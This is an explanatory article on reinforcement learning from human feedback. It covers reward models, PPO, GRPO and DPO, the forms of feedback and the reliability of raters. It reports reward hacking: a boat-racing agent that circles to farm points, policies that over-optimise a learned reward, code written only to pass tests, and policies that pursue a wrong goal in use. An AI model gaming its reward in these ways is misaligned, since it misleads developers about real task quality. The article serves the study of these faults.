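# Learning from human feedback in text, images, sound and control, and how feedback quality affects the learned reward

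## How models are trained on human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. Human feedback means any rating, comparison, correction or demonstration used in the training. A rater is the person who gives the feedback, or an AI model that stands in for one. Most of these methods turn the judgments into a number, called the reward, and adjust the model so that its outputs get higher rewards. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn programs that only continue a text into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to choose those that led to higher rewards.

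### Why learn a reward at all

The older practice is for engineers to write the reward themselves, and in a game the obvious choice is the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions, that was trained to maximise the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

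The learning algorithm had done its job. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and it prefers policies with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Circling the lagoon was a good plan for scoring points, because each lap added three more targets to the sum and the total was higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions for its predicted return, whether a program searches explicitly through possible futures or, like the boat, follows a policy trained to do so.

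The researchers cared about the true utility, which is how good an outcome really is for the people concerned. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and the true utility that changes which behaviour scores best. Many differences are harmless. Doubling every score in CoastRunners, or adding ten points to every race, would leave the best trajectory unchanged, but rewarding the boat for hitting targets changed it. DeepMind (2020) classed the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and pointed out that such bonuses can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus rewards the change in some fixed measure of the situation, such as the distance left to the finish, so a boat that circles back to where it began gains nothing. This would have fixed the boat's behaviour, but it is much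 less clear what the fixed measure would be for a considerate reply or a good summary. For tasks like these, it makes sense to learn the reward from people who can recognise a good result.

In its post, OpenAI had already named human feedback as a remedy and guessed that a very small amount of it might have stopped the circling. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without giving them the reward function. Non-expert raters compared pairs of short trajectory segments. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behaviour. Comparisons suited these tasks because, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes, people struggle to steer a simulated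 body with many joints and a non-human shape, or to judge its single actions, and find it more natural to say which stretch of behaviour they prefer. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first language models were tuned on preferences in 2019, followed by work on summarisation and then OpenAI's instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a simpler training method, still listed models for other kinds of input or output, such as images or sound, as future work. Developers now also use human preferences to train robots and models that generate images, video, speech and music.

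### From one comparison to a reward

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and a label recording which one the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real pair as its running example. Two language models were asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

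In the standard procedure, the developer first trains a language model on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. The InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 examples for this, and later recipes have used about a million. Next, the developer samples two answers to each of many requests, usually from the model in training (in the South African example they came from two different models), and asks raters to choose the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues note, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback have their own uses and drawbacks, but pairwise comparisons are the most common.

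The developer then fits a reward model to the labels. This is normally a copy of the language model with its final layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the score of an answer given the question. Fitting it takes a rater model, an assumption about how raters' choices depend on what they value. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

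P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. With a reward gap of 1 in A's favour, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So the reward has a scale with a definite meaning, namely how consistently raters would side with the better answer.

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a broader assumption that raters choose better options more often. A parameter β represents how reliably they do so, and the formula multiplies the difference in reward by β. When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, while a rater with β = 0 chooses at random. The plain Bradley–Terry formula sets β to 1 for everyone, which amounts to assuming that careful and hurried raters are equally reliable.

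Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other answer. The loss is 0.31 and the update is mild, proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the model instead scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the update is nearly three times as strong. Lambert reports that developers mostly go through the data only once, because further passes risk overfitting.

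The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 100 to the score of every answer would leave every probability unchanged. Because raters compare answers to the same question, adding a different constant for each question would also leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

### The objective and its solution

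Once the developer has a reward model, they can use it to train the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given question. The planning problem, which had many steps for the boat, now has only one. The question is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there are no later rewards to discount.

The naive objective would be to maximise the expected reward and nothing else. It works badly, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and its scores for anything far outside that range are guesswork. Language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

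maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request, y is an answer drawn from π, the policy being trained, and π₀ is the policy that training started from. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. To estimate it, one draws answers from π and averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability at the start. The result is 0 when the two policies are identical and large when π favours answers that π₀ would almost never have produced. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Many papers call this coefficient β, which can be confused with the β used for a rater's reliability.

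This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π* is optimal, we can rewrite the objective in terms of it, which gives λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*.

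The choice of λ can greatly change the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the starting policy gives the Zuma answer 80% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 20%, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer higher by 1. With λ = 1, the odds of the Ramaphosa answer grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability rises only to 40%, so the policy still gives the wrong answer more often even though the reward model scores the correct one higher. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the probability is 65%. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer practically every time. If the reward model had scored the Zuma answer higher by 1 instead, λ = 0.1 would have nearly eliminated the correct answer. The formula also shows that doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without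 knowing the scale of the rewards. An answer with a starting probability of zero can never appear, whatever its reward.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every text the model could write. Training algorithms therefore have to approach the solution without computing Z(x).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm behind the early chat assistants. The current policy writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another network, the value model, predicts the reward to expect at each point in the answer. The update makes tokens more probable if the result is better than predicted and less probable if it is worse. PPO also clips each update: once a token's probability has moved past a set limit, say 20% above its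 value when the policy wrote the answer, training gains nothing by pushing it further. Many small updates could still take the policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty limits the total distance. PPO needs a lot of memory and computation because it keeps up to four large models loaded (policy, frozen starting policy, reward model and value model) and constantly generates new answers.

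Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, does not use the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets +1.73 and the rest get −0.58 each. If all the answers score the same, the group provides no signal about which answers are better. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, and some researchers leave out the division for that reason. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. Many developers who train reasoning on problems with checkable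 answers have dropped the penalty, since a checker is harder to fool than a reward model. Without the penalty, training no longer aims at the solution above, and dropping it would be rash when the reward is learned from people.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution and turns it round. If π* is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be λ log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x). Bradley–Terry needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same question, so the term with Z(x), the one nobody can compute, cancels out. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy directly:

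loss = −log σ( λ · [ log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) ] )

where A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of A, relative to where it started, by more than that of B.

DPO is simpler because it trains on a stored set of preference pairs with two models, the policy and its frozen starting point, and needs no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training, and Lambert thinks most practitioners should start with it. The log-ratio in its loss still acts as a reward, despite DPO's reputation for doing without one. DPO also still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a mislabelled pair distorts the policy just as it would have distorted a reward model.

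Unlike PPO, DPO has no separate reward model to score new answers. PPO trains the policy on what it writes now, while DPO uses answers stored earlier, often written by other models. Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B, the probabilities of both can fall, as long as B's falls further. The lost probability shifts to other texts, possibly ones no rater has ever seen. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical effect is poorly understood. Without a reward model, a developer also has no score for ranking candidate answers, or for checking for odd preferences before the policy absorbs them. Newer variants recover some of these advantages by sampling from the policy during training and labelling the new pairs, but this makes them less simple.

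*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. Reviewing several later comparisons, including some that held the data fixed, Lambert puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but adds that the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. Liu and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on the situation. A separate reward model can help when feedback is scarce or the assumptions about raters are doubtful, and DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to express what the raters prefer. Their view seems the safest to act on, since neither method is better in every case.

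### Three different faults

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates problems that better practice could solve from those that would need something other than RLHF. Its examples come from the first chat assistants and are dated, but the sorting is still useful because different faults need different repairs. People tend to blame a model's bad behaviour on "the reward" or "bad data" without saying which fault they mean. The South African pair can illustrate three of these faults.

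Suppose the rater remembers Zuma as president and picks the first answer. The label is wrong, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the mistake. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste or inattention as solvable problems, and raters' inability to judge very difficult work as a fundamental one. To address wrong labels, developers must use better raters, give them more time, get a second opinion, or fit the reward model with a method that allows for errors.

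Now suppose the rater chooses correctly. The Ramaphosa answer is true, but it is also longer and more cautious than the other one, and it ends with advice to check a recent source. The label fits the rule "longer answers are better" as well as it fits "true answers are better". If the true answer is also the longer one in most pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length, and rechecking the labels won't reveal the problem because they are all correct. Casper and colleagues treat this misgeneralisation as a fundamental problem, because many different rewards can fit the same feedback even when the feedback is unlimited. Pairs that break the pattern, such as a long false answer and a short true one, would at least rule out the cruder mistakes.

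The remaining fault appears only when a policy is trained against the score. A reward model that scores answers with caveats slightly higher does little harm as long as it ranks answers like the two in the example. But training searches for whatever scores highest, and it may arrive at replies stuffed with warnings, which no rater ever saw or approved. Behaviour that raises the reward while lowering the true utility is called reward hacking. Over-optimisation is pushing the search so far that true utility falls while the reward still climbs. This fault requires an imperfect reward, but the damage depends on λ and on how long the training runs, so a reward model that works well enough under light optimisation can do serious harm under hard optimisation. The fault can also occur without any rater error, as it did with the boat in the lagoon, whose reward was written by hand.

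Each fault can be detected with a different check. Carefully re-rating a sample of the pairs exposes wrong labels. If the labels are right but the reward model still ranks new, well-judged pairs badly, it has learned the wrong pattern from them. If it ranks ordinary pairs well, but raters dislike the trained policy's answers even as the scores of those answers keep rising, the policy is exploiting the reward. Casper and colleagues describe another failure that these checks would miss. A policy can receive the right reward throughout training and still pursue the wrong goal in use, if the right and wrong goals coincided in every situation it trained on.

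## Choosing what feedback to collect and from whom

Before collecting feedback, the developer has to decide what kind to ask for. In the South African example, the rater only had to pick the better of two answers. They could instead have said how much better it was, given each answer a mark out of ten, or explained in writing what was wrong with the worse one. They could also have underlined "Jacob Zuma" as the error, replaced it with "Cyril Ramaphosa", or written a new answer. Someone who had copied one of the answers into a school essay could have reported what the teacher said. These forms of feedback take different amounts of time and give different information about the reward.

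### Comparing, grading and rating

A pairwise comparison is quick and easy for the rater, but each label gives the developer at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was or why. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) points out that the label is ambiguous when each answer is better in a different way, for example when one is more accurate and the other is better written. Ranking several answers provides more comparisons from the same reading, with six pairs from four answers, but ranking gets harder as the list grows.

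With ordered grades, the rater picks the better answer and also says whether it is "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. This adds little work, because the rater has already read both answers. But raters often use the grades differently, so one may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better".

An absolute rating scores one answer on its own. Unlike pairwise choices, ratings allow comparisons across questions. But raters use scales inconsistently, tend towards the middle scores and are influenced by the order of the items. Rubrics are meant to make ratings more consistent by splitting quality into written criteria, each worth set points.

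In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to each task at three levels of quality, then collected about 1,500 rubric scores and 1,500 pairwise choices from practising lawyers. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order much better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores (1 would be a perfect match), and took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, with pairwise choices favouring the response meant to be better 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%, so much of the advantage appeared only when the researchers pooled many comparisons.

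That doesn't prove rubrics are worse, because the researchers created the quality differences themselves by varying the prompt, and other rubrics might have captured them. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which rubric-based rewards trained models to follow instructions better than preference-based ones did. A rubric records the reasons for each score, which helps when a developer can list the requirements in advance. Comparisons seem better for qualities that experts recognise but struggle to describe, such as persuasiveness.

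### Explaining, marking and fixing

A written critique such as "The argument lacks evidence" gives a developer far more information than a vote for the other answer, but it takes longer to write, and another model usually has to turn it into a training signal. In one common method, a model revises the answer according to the comment and developers then train on the revision. The same survey measured how much binary labels, scores and comments each contributed to recovering raters' overall preference in HelpSteer3, a public dataset. The binary labels carried most of the information, which is unsurprising because the target was itself a preference. Comments were more useful for explaining why scores were high or low and why raters disagreed.

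Raters can mark the part of an answer that is wrong. These marks are most valuable in long work such as a proof, where a single verdict on the result doesn't identify which of forty steps was wrong. The rater has to check every step, which is slow and often takes expertise. Omissions are awkward to mark, and treating every unmarked step as approved is risky because the rater may have stopped reading carefully.

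A correction shows how to fix a fault. It also yields a preference pair without extra labelling, with the edited version preferred to the original. Raters fix only what they notice, so the edited version is better than the original but may still not be good. A demonstration is an example of the task done well. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a correction usually covers a few steps, while a demonstration nearly always covers much more, often the whole task. Demonstrations need raters who can do the task themselves, and they don't show why the rater acted that way. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. For example, a driver who always keeps to the right-hand lane may want to drive safely, save fuel or take the next exit.

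Feedback on outcomes can be the cheapest kind to collect when a program produces it, as with software tests. Otherwise it arrives late, and a single verdict has to cover every step that led to the outcome. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Yang and colleagues decided against using court results to measure the quality of legal briefs, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is on its side. Knowing the outcome can also distort a rater's judgment of the decision that led to it.

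### Treating every form as a choice

A developer who collects several of these forms needs a way to fit one reward to all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, even if nobody ever lists the options. Since only behaviour has a reward, a "grounding function" ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. The rater then follows Boltzmann rationality:

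P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

For a comparison, C contains two trajectories and ψ leaves them unchanged, so the formula becomes Bradley–Terry with a β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to cross a room with a rug in the middle. The direct path takes four steps on the rug, and a detour avoids the rug but adds two steps. There are two candidate rewards. Under "protect the rug", each step on the rug lowers the reward by 1 and each extra step lowers it by 0.5. Under "be quick", only the extra steps lower the reward, also by 0.5 each. The owner looks at both paths and picks the detour. With β = 1, an owner who wants to protect the rug would pick the detour 95% of the time (reward −1, against −4 for the direct path), and an owner who wants speed would pick it 27% of the time (−1 against 0). If both rewards were equally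 likely beforehand, the probability of "protect the rug" is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 78%.

Now suppose that the owner is shown nothing and simply pushes the robot sideways as it sets off along the direct path. The options are all the pushes the owner could have given, including none. A push happens at one moment and a reward belongs to a whole path, so the grounding function has to fill in the rest:

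ψ(Δq) = ξ + A⁻¹Δq

Here ξ is the path the robot had planned, Δq is the push, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring moments while the start and end stay fixed. To keep the sums short, allow only three options:

| Option | Steps on the rug | Extra steps | Reward if "protect the rug" | Reward if "be quick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Gentle push | 2 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
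| Firm push | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The owner pushes firmly. The formula gives that choice a probability of 79% under "protect the rug" and 19% under "be quick", which raises the probability of "protect the rug" from 50% to 81%. This is slightly higher than after the comparison, because the owner also chose not to push gently. Neither kind of feedback shows whether the owner cares about the robot reaching the far side, since every available path ends there. A demonstration would show this, because the owner could have walked anywhere.

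The same method covers less obvious signals. Switching a robot off is treated as choosing to have it stay still for the rest of the task over what it was about to do. People tend to praise or scold relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a scolding as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over what actually happened. Marking the best stretch of a trajectory is a choice among all stretches of that length. Because each piece of feedback yields a probability, a developer can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each form of feedback. The inference can go wrong when the software assumes options the person didn't have. If the owner's arm was too short for a firm push, for example, the robot's software will infer too much from a gentle one.

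### Which form reveals most

Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which a program chose the most informative kind of feedback to request at each step. Demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning the learned reward. InstructGPT's training also used demonstrations first and then comparisons.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, help explain the pattern. They measured how many candidate rewards remain consistent with the feedback in small grid worlds. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidates, because each one ranks a path above every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they eventually also rank bad paths against worse ones. The proof assumes that the teacher never errs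 and can compare paths with different starting points. The second assumption gives comparisons their advantage over corrections. Both responses in a language model's preference pair answer the same question, so this advantage may not carry over.

The learned reward also depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. In a grid world with lava, the reward was learned better from emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops tended to come just before the lava, while few of the random pairs contrasted a path that touched lava with one that didn't. If the training layout never offers a certain trade-off, feedback collected there can't show how people would settle it.

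Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six forms of feedback on ten control and driving tasks, with 10,000 items of each form. Other forms matched and sometimes beat comparisons. Descriptive feedback, here scores for whole clusters of similar situations, generally gave the best results and held up better than ratings or comparisons when the researchers added noise. But a program computed all the feedback from the true reward, and real people would find it hard to score such clusters. The study is good evidence that comparisons are not always best, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

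### What ordered grades add

Developers who collect grades have often thrown them away or used them by rule of thumb. For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried requiring a reward gap that was larger by 3 for "significantly better", by 2 for "better" and by 1 for "slightly better", but nothing in the Bradley–Terry model says what these numbers should be. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the data. Their method takes the reward gap s between two answers and places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, one between each grade and the next. The probability of a grade is then

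P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

with σ the logistic function from before. Take seven grades with invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. With a reward gap of 2, the rater says "much better" about 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "about equal" 11%, and prefers the other answer 8% of the time. Training adjusts the reward and the thresholds together to make the observed grades probable. It needs a penalty on large thresholds, since otherwise it could keep lowering the loss by stretching both without limit.

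To see what this gains, the researchers trained two reward models from the same language model on the same data, one on yes-or-no preferences and one on grades. They then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known:

| | Yes-or-no labels | Ordered grades | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 | −35% |
| Mean reward gap when wrong | 3.83 | 0.50 | −87% |
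| Largest gap when wrong | about 20 | about 2.5 | |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and a gap of 0.5 means 62%. Confident mistakes give a policy the most to exploit. Still, the 87% reduction probably overstates the gain, because these are raw gaps and the penalty on thresholds also limits the scale of the rewards. If the second model's scores were all just smaller, a smaller λ in policy training would bring the problem back. The drop in the number of errors is more reliable because it doesn't depend on scale.

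The method's lead over other ways of using grades is less consistent. Its best version had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations of starting model, dataset and benchmark. It copes well with raters who draw the lines between grades differently. Moving every training grade one step up or down at random left accuracy on RewardBench at 85%, about the same as with clean grades (84%), whereas replacing half the grades with random ones cut it to 76%. Since grading adds so little work, it makes sense to collect grades whenever raters are already comparing answers.

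### Users, crowd workers, experts and AI

Users know what they wanted, and they often say so without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. A model judged that 48% of them would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest were personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. To test whether such feedback helps, the researchers also added faults to good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect, and had two models repair them. The larger model fixed 96% of the faults with simulated user feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller one fixed 78% with it and 43% without. Results on real conversations also suggested that feedback helps, though there the AI judge that decided whether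 a fault was fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator.

Paid crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but their usable labels can cost more than the advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 41 crowd workers decided whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than those from crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. A short paid trial on questions with known answers would show whether a crowd is the cheaper option.

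Experts can judge work that other people can't, but they are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour and the whole dataset at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. Experts also may not agree on a single right answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that their disagreement on subjective questions is often meaningful, and a majority vote would erase it.

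AI raters are usually far cheaper than human raters, though the saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 per example for labels from three crowd workers, and estimates at most $0.0025 for a model run on one's own hardware. A top commercial model cost about $0.36. A large number of cheap labels can also make up for their lower quality. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, classifiers trained on 25,000 AI labels costing $29 did better than those trained on $316 worth of human labels in three cases out of four.

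The classifiers tended to be more confident in their mistakes with AI labels, though. They were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes with human labels, compared with 11–30% with labels from one AI model and 21–39% with labels from another. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of the mistakes with AI labels. An answer's length or its position in the pair can also sway AI graders.

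More seriously, AI raters can miss the same faults as the models they judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the larger model had fixed a damaged answer only when it had the feedback. A strong AI judge, shown the repaired and unrepaired versions side by side, chose the repaired one just 55% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, though the doubt about who had fixed what applies here too. If this holds more widely, AI raters are least reliable in the cases where human feedback would help most.

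Requiring several AI raters to agree partly guards against wrong labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three AI judges to compare grammar corrections. Among pairs where people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 58% of the time when they split. Keeping only the unanimous pairs improves the labels, but it also removes the hard cases, and nearly a quarter of the remaining labels still differ from the human consensus.

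A developer can test whether an AI may replace a particular group of human raters. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) uses the Alt-Test, which leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the AI agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did. The test allows the AI more leeway when it would replace experts (0.2) than crowd workers (0.1), since replacing an expert saves more. It needs a sample that several people have rated independently. Reading the AI's mistakes as well as counting them is useful, because a model can pass on average and still fail on one kind of case.

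The table below suggests a starting point for some common tasks.

| Task | Feedback to collect | Raters | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and general helpfulness of chat replies | Comparisons with ordered grades | Screened crowd workers, with AI for volume | Preference for longer answers |
| Legal, medical or other professional writing | Comparisons, with a short written reason | Domain experts | Real disagreement between experts |
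| Tasks with requirements that can be listed | Rubric scores | Trained raters or AI, checked by experts | Qualities missing from the rubric |
| Mathematics and other long reasoning | Marks on the faulty step, plus a check of the result | Experts and automatic checkers | Right results from wrong steps |
| Software | Test results, plus comparisons for readability | Automatic tests and experienced programmers | Code written only to pass the tests |
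| Finding faults in a released assistant | Users' complaints and corrections | Users | Personal wishes mistaken for general ones |
| Sorting large volumes of simple content | Category labels | AI, with people rating a random sample | Confident errors on particular topics |
| A new robot skill | Demonstrations first, comparisons later | People who can do the task | Pairs that differ in nothing important |
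| A robot already in use | Corrections and emergency stops | The people working beside it | Wrong guesses about what the person could have done |

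## Measuring how reliable the feedback is

Some labels will be misleading even if a developer chooses the raters and the form of feedback carefully. Suppose a rater preferred the Zuma answer to the Ramaphosa answer. They may have clicked the wrong button, favoured whichever answer came first, or disliked the advice to check a recent source. They may also not have known who the president was, or been worn out by hours of reading disturbing material. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single label, but each one leaves a different pattern in a large set of labels and needs a different fix.

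### Five sources of imperfect labels

Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice can reveal random mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them repeated 75 judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". If each judgment independently has a probability ε of being reversed by mistake, called the flip rate, two judgments match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 20%. The true rate may be lower, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

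Some inconsistent ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Inconsistent ratings can also bias the overall result. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This may be partly because a careless rating of a very harmful request can only err towards "harmless".

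Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so it shows up as a correlation between the labels and something that shouldn't affect them, such as the order of presentation. The developer can easily test for order bias by randomising the order, because every position should then win equally often if raters are unbiased. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people choosing among four answers ranked the one in the last position best 28.6% of the time, slightly above the expected 25%. AI models simulating those people chose the first position 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. AI raters differ in which position they favour. On average, the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer, while the three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) favoured the second. The developer therefore needs to test each AI rater separately, by swapping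 the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

Length is harder to test because longer answers are often better. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would prefer an answer by 1.15, so 500 more characters would double them. Some of that preference may have been for the content. A cleaner test uses pairs that people consider equally good. When people in *PRIMEAPE* called a pair a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Public voting sites have further problems. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a site run by the French government, warns that a fast answer may seem better than a slow one and that some users vote without reading both.

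Raters who really disagree about values give different answers from one another, but each gives much the same answer when asked again. Such disagreement tends to be greater on matters of taste. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters would pass any test of their own consistency, so the developer has to ask them what they meant.

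Raters who lack expertise can still agree perfectly. If three raters all think Zuma is still South Africa's president, they will agree and all be wrong. Yang and colleagues, who studied lawyers' judgments, warn that raters may converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality. To detect shared errors, developers need questions with known answers or a sample that specialists have rated, including hard cases, where missing knowledge matters most.

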